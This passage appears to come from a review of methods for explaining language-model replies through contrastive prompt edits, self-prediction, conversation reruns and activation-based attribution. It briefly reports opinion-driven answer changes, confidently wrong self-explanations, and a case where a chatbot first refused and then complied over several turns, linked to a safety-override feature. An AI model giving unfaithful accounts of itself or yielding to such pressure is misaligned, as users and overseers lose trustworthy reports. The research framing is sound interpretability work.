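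In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by "max" and then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma said the upper limit was about 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30.

From that pair alone, readers could not tell whether the particular words "max" and "min" matter or whether any names that suggest a limit would have the same effect. In further edits, the error rate was 57% with "upper" and "lower" and 10% with "multiplier" and "offset", so names that suggest limits matter in general. Renaming only one parameter also removed most of the errors, which shows that the mistake depends largely on the two names appearing together. Adding a comment that explained what the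 parameters do reduced the rate only to 73%. Several contrasts from one prompt can therefore support a prediction about other prompts that no single contrast would support.

Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims for others to judge. Each claim is that an edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard the cases in between. The false claims are hard to recognise as false because they come from edits that the investigator expected to change the behaviour.

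The wide gap between the cutoffs makes the labels fairly reliable. An edit with no real effect would move a rate by 50 points in fewer than one in 5,000 attempts, so even a search over 15 edits would rarely find a false contrast. CELL's rule accepts an edit after one response above the threshold, which gives far less protection against false contrasts.

A predictor then reads the original prompt and response and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features.

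| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. This is probably because the tools describe what the activations represent but seldom how that affects the model's behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly attributed the behaviour to the edited feature in only three of 479 true claims. The predictors could only read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that intervene on a model's internals.

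The "no tool" column matters more for contrastive explanations. A strong language model that has seen one prompt and one response already ranks a true claim above a false one about four times in five, so an explanation is useful to it only if it improves on that. The prediction test for a contrastive pair, with language models as observers, would show them the result of one edit and then ask about another edit to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues didn't run this test, but they have released the full record of their experiments, so someone else could run it with little extra work. They would need to remove near duplicates, since a reader who has seen the result for "a" and "b" learns little by predicting the result for "x" and "y".

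### Behaviour too unstable to explain

Karvonen and colleagues exclude many of their findings from the main test. Some behaviour shifts with minor changes in phrasing for no apparent reason. For example, the heroine of a story might be Sarah with one wording of the prompt and Anna with another. The researchers don't expect anyone to predict such effects, so they have a language model rate how concrete each proposed cause is, then drop the vague ones, which removes between a third and two thirds of the claims. They also drop edits that changed more than one thing.

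Another filter tests whether an effect still appears when a second agent makes the edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and is free to word the edit differently. About 90% of the remaining claims passed, so few of these effects depended on the edit's exact wording. The rate for prompt edits in general is probably lower, because an earlier filter had already removed claims with vague causes.

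The exclusions are reasonable for comparing tools, and they don't change the main result, since the tools were no more useful on the unfiltered claims. They matter more for a user with a single puzzling reply, who can't tell in advance whether it has a stable cause. CELL would still return a contrast for the name Sarah if its scoring function counted a change of name, though the correct finding would be that almost any edit changes the name. An evaluation of contrastive explanations should therefore keep such cases and count a finding of no stable reason as a success. The share of claims that CHIVE's filters removed doesn't show how common these cases are, because CHIVE starts from behaviour that Opus considered unexpected and that occurred in at least 30% of responses.

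Vague effects are also partly predictable. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour. On new claims with vague causes, it scored 0.848, compared with 0.822 for Opus. The small model may have learned which kinds of edit usually affect it without learning a reason that a person could state.

### When a model's own explanation helps

After the same training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B matched Opus on claims from investigations they had not seen. Some of the improvement carried over to a different test, in which users add their own opinion to a question and the model then says whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still said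 yes too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

A model's ability to predict its own behaviour after this training doesn't seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when the models were swapped.

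Teaching the models to write explanations worked less well. Without training, their explanations didn't help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested explanations from 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and unlike the two studies of precision they measured how well predictors do without an explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

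> normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

The tasks were decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each case lists a few features, and the new cases come from the same dataset and differ in at most two of them. Mayne and colleagues keep the new cases close because predicting the model's answers to distant ones depends on other knowledge about the model. In their example, a model judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would have to know what weight the model assigns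 to the bill. The same caution applies to choosing new prompts for a contrastive pair.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. If a model's explanation is that a patient's age outweighs his normal cholesterol, this is directly relevant to its answer for a patient who differs only in age or cholesterol. A long chat prompt contains many more details that could affect the answer, so an explanation may omit the one that the next edit changes. CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised its investigator, whereas the heart patients are ordinary cases. The predictors differed as well. The five in the positive study were mostly small or inexpensive models, and in Karvonen and colleagues' test only weak predictors benefited.

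Free-text chatbot answers resemble CHIVE's material more closely, which is a reason to expect little from verbal explanations of them. But Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from only two models, both answering without a reasoning stage. It is unknown whether the strongest current models explain their open-ended replies any better, and Mayne and colleagues describe the extension to free text as unsolved.

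Most of the gain in the positive study also had little to do with self-knowledge. The gain was 30% to 36% when predictors read the model's own explanation, and 28% to 33% when they read one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The difference is statistically reliable, but roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from reasoning that another capable model could supply. A contrastive pair has an advantage here because its evidence is the model's own behaviour.

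One of their examples shows how a contrast can correct a verbal explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. The two answers together suggest that the choice depended on gender, which the explanation had left out. However, each prompt was sampled only once, so both need repeated sampling before anyone relies on the comparison. In a check on two other models, sampling variation explained some, but not most, of the failed predictions.

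### Asking a model for the edit that would change its answer

If a model could name a small edit that would change its own answer, there would be no need to search for one. The prompted baseline in CELL's experiments did badly at this, but it is hard to say how close its attempts came, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked on a free-text prompt. The smallest edit can be found in classification tasks with few possible inputs.

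Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, built three such tasks. In one, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The other two are about house prices and heart disease, and use four features each. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every one and find the smallest change that would reverse any answer. They then asked seven models to edit inputs so that their own predictions would change, and tested each edit in a fresh session.

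| | Asked for an edit that changes the answer | Asked for the smallest such edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that worked, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Edits that were the smallest possible, average of all tasks | 3% | 15% |
| How far o3's working edits overshot (income, house prices, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

In the bottom row, 1 is the greatest distance between any two inputs. When the models weren't asked for small edits, they made changes so large that the answer was almost certain to change. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an edit changes the answer, but users learn almost nothing from it about the point at which the answer changes. When the models had to make the smallest edit, it was usually too small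 to change the answer, and users who believed them would have been wrong about what the answer depended on.

Random variation doesn't explain the failures. Llama 3.3 70B gave much the same answers on the income task under 50 rewordings of the question, and 91% of its failed edits failed under all 50. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. They found that one DeepSeek model, in its written reasoning, worked out what some outside system would decide. Instructing that model to predict its own answers raised the share of edits that worked from 21% to only 23%.

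They found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by contrast, reports that each doubling in model size raised the share of working edits by 12 percentage points. It used film reviews and pairs of sentences, and most of the edits stayed close to the original text.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. The second study's models start at 1 billion parameters, while the smallest in the first has 27 billion, so the improvement may occur mostly among small models. It can't continue for long, because the six doublings from 1 to 64 billion parameters already account for 72 points. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review changes few words and will usually reverse the verdict, whereas the income task requires identifying the age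 at which the prediction changes. Finally, the second study measured how much of the original text was kept, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

It also found that an edit can be more convincing but explain the model's answer less well. When a model first had to list its reasons and then change only the parts of the text it had given as reasons, its edits agreed better with the evidence that human annotators had marked, but fewer of them changed the model's answer.

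Both studies concern classification, and free text is unlikely to be easier, since the model would also have to predict how a scoring function will rate its new response. An untested edit from the model is therefore weak evidence about what its answer depended on. But once someone has run the edit and its control repeatedly, it doesn't matter where the edit came from. CHIVE's investigator is also a language model, and it guesses which edits will matter. Its wrong guesses do little harm because CHIVE measures the effect of every edit. A language model could similarly help CELL by suggesting edits that the infilling model is unlikely to make, which the search could then test alongside its own.

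## Explaining a reply in a multi-turn conversation

By the fifth reply in a chat, the prompt is the whole conversation so far, and the chatbot has written much of it. A user who asks why it gave that reply may be thinking of her latest message, something she mentioned at the start, or one of the chatbot's own earlier remarks. Editing any of these might change the reply, but editing an earlier message might also have changed the messages between it and the reply.

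### How CELL explains a conversation

*CELL your Model* treats the conversation history as the prompt and edits only the chatbot's earlier messages. It tries edits until a rating of the next reply crosses a threshold.

The ratings follow six maxims of good conversation that Erik Miehling, one of the paper's authors, published with others in 2024: quantity, quality, relevance, manner, benevolence and transparency. The first four come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give enough information, tell the truth, keep to the point and express themselves clearly. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rates the replies against these maxims. Its prompt contains one requirement, such as helpfulness, and examples of replies that meet it and replies that don't, followed by the conversation history and the reply to rate. In one example, a user says he isn't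 feeling well. A reply that asks about his symptoms and recommends a doctor is labeled helpful, and "Oh dear" is labeled unhelpful. Mixtral labels each reply several times, and the score is the average of those labels.

Luss and colleagues print four conversations.

| Conversation | Edit to the assistant's earlier turns | Effect on the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for directions | Less serious and less relevant | Much less helpful, with insufficient directions |
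| A roommate in danger | An earlier reply changed | Less urgent |
| An event | More excited, as if taking part | More informative |
| A simple question and answer | One word changed | Less helpful, because it answers a different question |

They don't report how often the search succeeds on conversations or whether people agree with Mixtral's ratings. The four chosen examples show that the method can produce such pairs, but not how often the pairs are good.

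In at least two of the four, the edit changed the assistant's manner. That may be why those edits worked, since a language model tends to continue a text in the same style, and one flippant turn makes another more likely. "The directions were helpful because the assistant had been serious earlier" may then be a true account of the model, but a user can do little with this explanation because she doesn't write the assistant's turns. Luss and colleagues have developers in mind, and suggest using the pairs as training data in which one quality of a reply gets worse and the others stay the same. Like red teaming, this use requires only a better reply and a worse one, and it doesn't matter whether the edit caused the difference.

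The restriction to assistant turns matters most in the conversation about the roommate, where Luss and colleagues attribute the urgency of the original reply to the statement that the roommate was harming themself. Editing an assistant turn can support this attribution only if that turn contained the statement and the edit removed it. If the user had also made the statement, the user's mention was still in the history when the reply became less urgent, so it can't have been enough to produce the urgency by itself. Removing the user's and the assistant's mentions separately and together would show what each contributed.

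### Which history the rater reads

In the one-word example, helpfulness fell because the new reply answered a different question, much like "a balanced diet" in IBM's tutorial. Whether such a reply counts as unhelpful depends on the conversation history given to Mixtral with it.

*CELL your Model* does not specify whether the scoring function uses the original or the edited history. The function takes the original prompt and the two responses as inputs, which suggests that it uses the original history. But the sentence that defines the function also lists the edited prompt, and the general description of the search allows a score to use any of the prompts and responses. The one-word example fits the original history better, since a reply to a different question is most obviously unhelpful when the rater can see the question the user asked.

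A table with invented scores for helpfulness shows how much this could matter.

| | Rated with the original history | Rated with the edited history |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive reply | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the rater always reads the original history, helpfulness falls by 0.6, so the pair counts as a contrast at a threshold of 0.5. If it reads each reply with the history that produced it, helpfulness falls by only 0.1, and the pair doesn't count. The second approach also has a fault, because a score can change a lot even if the chatbot gives the same reply to both histories. The original reply, for example, loses 0.4 when the rater reads it with the edited history.

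Rating all four combinations of history and reply takes two more sets of labels but no further calls to the chatbot. If one reply is worse than the other with both histories, it is worse in itself. In the table, the contrastive reply is worse with one history and better with the other, so the edit changed what the reply was about but not the quality of the chatbot's help.

### What changes when the prompt is a conversation

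CELL's infilling model rewrites text that the chatbot wrote, and may produce a turn that the chatbot would almost never write. In that case, the contrastive pair shows how the chatbot continues text unlike its own. An investigator could get more realistic alternatives by resampling the earlier turn from the chatbot and looking for versions that lead to a different reply. But two samples of a turn usually differ in many words, so it would be harder to tell which difference mattered. Even if an earlier turn reliably affects the reply, this doesn't explain why the chatbot wrote that turn.

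The same information can also appear more than once in a conversation. Suppose a user says that her knee has hurt for a month, and the assistant answers that a month is a long time. If the investigator changes "a month" to "two days" only in the user's message, the history still contains "a month" in the assistant's reply. The final advice may then stay the same even though it depends on how long the knee has hurt. The two mentions are redundant causes, like the two phrases that each trigger a refusal. Such redundancy is probably common in chats because assistants often restate what users tell them.

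Long conversations require more calls to search. If a conversation has 20 turns of 80 words and the assistant wrote half of them, splitting the assistant's turns into three-word pieces gives about 270 pieces. The greedy search would then need about 270 calls for its first round and could need over 36,000 in all. A budget of 100 calls would leave most of the pieces untested. Edit distance also becomes misleading, because replacing an entire turn gives a distance of 0.05, which is less than the 0.08 for changing one word in the New York question. For conversations, the number of turns changed and the edit distance within each would be more informative.

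### Three ways to rerun a conversation

An investigator who edits an early turn has to decide what to do with the later turns. Let u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃, a₃ be three user messages and the assistant's replies to them. Suppose she changes a₁ to a₁′ and wants to know how this affects a₃. Let M be the chatbot and S a simulated user, and let "~" mean "is sampled from". She has three options.

> Frozen: a₃′ ~ M(u₁, a₁′, u₂, a₂, u₃).
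>
> Replayed: a₂′ ~ M(u₁, a₁′, u₂), then a₃′ ~ M(u₁, a₁′, u₂, a₂′, u₃).
>
> Simulated: u₂′ ~ S(u₁, a₁′), a₂′ ~ M(u₁, a₁′, u₂′), and so on to the end.

After an edit to one turn, a frozen rerun keeps every other turn and regenerates only the last reply. A replay keeps the user's turns but also regenerates the chatbot's turns after the edit. A simulation regenerates the user's later turns too, usually with another language model standing in for the user. CELL treats the history as a prompt, so its reruns are frozen. If the edited turn is the chatbot's last one before the reply, a frozen rerun and a replay are the same, because there are no chatbot turns in between to regenerate.

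The three can give different answers. Suppose a runner says that her knee hurts, and the assistant asks whether it swells. She answers, "Yes, after long runs." The assistant says that swelling suggests an irritated joint and recommends two weeks of rest. When she asks about her race on Sunday, the assistant tells her to skip it. The edit changes "swell" to "ache" in the assistant's question. For simplicity, assume the assistant always gives the same reply to the same history. The investigator runs 20 simulations.

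| Rerun | What the user's answer now means | Assistant's second reply | Advice about the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Her knee aches after long runs | Still recommends rest because of swelling | Skip it |
| Replayed | Her knee aches after long runs | Suggests shorter runs | Run if it doesn't hurt |
| Simulated, 12 of 20 | Her knee aches and also swells | Recommends rest | Skip it |
| Simulated, 8 of 20 | Her knee aches | Suggests shorter runs | Run if it doesn't hurt |

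In the frozen rerun, the question seems to have had no effect, because the assistant's second reply still mentions the swelling. The rerun shows that the question's wording didn't matter once that reply existed, but it would be wrong to conclude that asking about swelling made no difference to the advice.

The replay shows that effect but exaggerates it, because the user's recorded words answer a question she was never asked and she has no chance to mention the swelling. In the simulations, she mentions it unprompted in 12 of 20 conversations, so the edit changes the advice in only 40% of them.

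That 40% is closest to what people usually mean when they ask what would have happened, but its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated user is. The simulator has to be told that the knee swells, and a recorded chat leaves out most facts of this kind. It may also mention symptoms more readily than a real patient does. Anyone who explains a conversation should therefore state which kind of rerun they used and, for a simulation, which facts the simulated user was given.

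### Replacing one turn and replaying the rest

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used replay to find out which of a model's own turns affect its final answer. A simulated user gave the models instructions piece by piece for 627 tasks with scoring rules, such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. All five models scored lower than when they got the full instructions at once, losing from 14 points out of 100 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 22 (Qwen3-14B).

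Li and colleagues' method, *Turn Surgery*, replaces one assistant turn with the word "Acknowledged". It then replays the recorded user messages, has the model generate its later turns again, and scores the final answer. They applied it to 237 conversations in which the piecemeal instructions had lowered the score, testing about six turns in each. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of individual replacements raised the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. A turn's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of replacing it.

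The choice of conversations skews the results towards improvement. In 157 of them the answer could only pass or fail, and all 157 answers had failed, so no replacement could score worse. All the harmful replacements come from the other 80 conversations, where they make up about a third of replacements.

Some of the improvements may also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues compare each replay with the original score rather than with replays of the unedited conversation. A replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of the pass-or-fail conversations. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of passing when rerun without edits, six reruns would produce at least one pass 47% of the time.

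The true chance is unknown. It should be low because the models ran at temperature zero, but it isn't negligible. When Li and colleagues retested 60 of the largest effects twice, 43 fell into the same class (better, unchanged or worse) all three times. Most of these effects therefore seem real. Replaying the unedited conversations as often as the edited ones would show how many of the rest are also real.

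Another of their experiments wasn't limited to failures. In 2,973 conversations, they replaced every assistant turn except the last with "Acknowledged" and regenerated only the final answer. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but there were large changes in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on code. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 without its own turns. Among pass-or-fail tasks, 50.9% of the failures became successes and 14.7% of the successes became failures.

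Li and colleagues also checked whether the shorter history was responsible. In 264 conversations, they controlled for length by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original turn. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the length of the history explains little of the effect, although such long repetition is unusual input for a model.

Turn Surgery could test a contrastive explanation that cites something the assistant wrote earlier. If replacing that turn with "Acknowledged" reliably changes the reply, the turn matters, but the test can't show which words were responsible because it removes them all at once. If the reply stays the same, the explanation is doubtful but not refuted, since another turn may contain the same information. A closer test would replace the turn with its contrastive version in one set of replays and with a paraphrase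 of the original in another.

Replay suits these tasks better than it would suit an ordinary chat, because the simulated user mostly supplies the next piece of the instructions, which makes sense whatever the assistant has just written. In an ordinary chat, a user might write "Yes, after long runs", which makes sense only as an answer to a particular question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any effect an edited turn would have had on the user's later messages.

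### Tracing a statement back through the turns

Replay needs a new run for every turn it tests. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) instead uses the finished transcript to trace a statement back to the source of its information. In the paper's example, an airline's chatbot tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution gives the most weight to the turn just before, a record of the cancellation that contains nothing about insurance. The statement comes from an earlier message, in which the chatbot decided that the customer was eligible by combining the customer's health reason with the insurance field of a record it had looked up.

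The method applies an existing attribution method repeatedly.

1. It weights every earlier sentence for its influence on the statement, gives each turn the weight of its strongest sentence, and keeps the top three turns.
2. If the user wrote one of these turns, or it contains the operator's instructions, the trace stops there.
3. If the turn is the output of a tool, such as a database, the trace moves to the assistant turn that called the tool.
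4. If the assistant wrote the turn, the method starts again with that turn as the text to explain, going back up to eight steps.

The test set has 3,970 statements from 685 conversations with tool-using chatbots. GPT-5.4 chose the statements, and four language models independently mapped the turns behind each one. A majority vote usually settled differences between their maps. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of the first model's maps and accepted 95%, some with minor faults. Tang and colleagues measured *source recall*, the share of a statement's original sources that a trace finds. When the traces used weights from a model's attention, source recall was 11–38% for a single pass and 82–94% for the repeated method. These ranges cover four small open models and two sets of conversations.

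High source recall doesn't show that the model used the sources found. In one control, Tang and colleagues replaced attention with the similarity between embeddings, which contains no information about the model that wrote the reply. Repeated tracing still found 81% of the sources in one set of conversations and 77% in the other. The control was much worse at identifying the links between turns, scoring 37 out of 100 on the first set, compared with 70 for attention. But the benchmark records where information appears in a transcript, and they acknowledge that this may differ from what caused the model to write a statement.

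Li and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention to a turn did not distinguish turns whose replacement improved the final score from those whose replacement made no difference. This is a reason to be cautious about attention too.

Another version of the tracing comes closer to testing whether a statement depends on particular parts of the history. It blocks parts at random and measures how far the statement's probability falls. Source recall rose from 22–41% to 76–85% with this version, but it requires 64 extra runs for each step of the trace.

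A trace would be most useful to a contrastive explanation before the search begins. It can narrow a long history to a few turns worth editing and show when a frozen rerun will be misleading. In a frozen rerun of the airline example, changing the customer's health reason would probably not change the promise of a refund, because the chatbot's message about eligibility would still be there. But a trace, like any attribution, doesn't provide a second reply to compare with the first. Traces are also untested on ordinary chats, since nearly all the long chains in the benchmark involve tools.

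Tang and colleagues also provide evidence on how well recorded user messages fit when a conversation is replayed. They had two of their models rewrite every assistant turn, then kept only the statements whose full chain of sources remained.

| Conversations | Average turns | Statements in the main test | Left after Llama's replay | Left after Qwen's replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | 17 | 493 | 291 | 242 |
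| TauBench | 27 | 3,099 | 398 | 319 |

When a different model rewrote every turn, nearly nine in ten statements dropped out of the longer conversations. Turn Surgery should lose fewer because editing one turn disturbs a conversation far less. Even so, an evaluator who replays long chats should check whether the user's messages still make sense, and report how many conversations failed the check.

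### Features that describe a whole turn

Replays and transcripts cannot establish mechanism, meaning that the chatbot's computation used the content that the edit changed. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) examine the model's activations one turn at a time. A sparse autoencoder normally breaks the activations at each token into labelled features, many of which detect only particular words. Der and colleagues first average the activations over a turn, which gives a single set of features describing the whole turn, such as its topic or tone.

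The next step is to build a graph whose links are estimates of how strongly each feature affects features in later layers, including those of later turns. For a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, the graph has about 5,000 nodes, compared with about 128,000 if each token had its own features.

To check the links, Der and colleagues nudged a feature throughout its turn and measured the change in the feature at the other end of the link. They did this for the 40 strongest links in each graph, using three kinds of feature and 300 conversations, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The changes nearly always went in the predicted direction. Their sizes matched the predictions less well for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds, and less well as conversations got longer, though none of the conversations had more than six turns.

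One of their case studies partly resembles a contrastive explanation. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. For each question, they compared the related paragraph's influence with its influence when the question was neutral. Its influence was higher with the related question in all eight cases, but by no more than 1.8 percentage points. When the question was a multiplication, the paragraph about mathematics accounted for 7.0% of the influence of the instructions, less than an even share of one twelfth (8.3%). It took the comparison with a neutral question to identify the right paragraph, because the shares of influence alone would not have done so.

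In another case, over 14 turns, a chatbot first refused a request, then complied, and finally began repeating itself. Der and colleagues traced the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The explanation is plausible, but they chose the conversation and assembled the final graph by hand. They did not edit the earlier turns to see whether the repetition would stop.

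A contrastive pair could supply that missing test. For the roommate conversation, the graph could also show whether a feature for danger to a person was active in the edited turn and influenced the features of the urgent reply. An investigator could then suppress that feature, and if the reply became less urgent, that would be evidence that the feature helped produce the urgency. Der and colleagues measured how their interventions affected other features, not the text of replies, so nobody knows how well this would work. Averaging over a turn also blurs the one-word differences on which many contrastive explanations depend, so the method suits edits that change the topic or tone of a whole turn.
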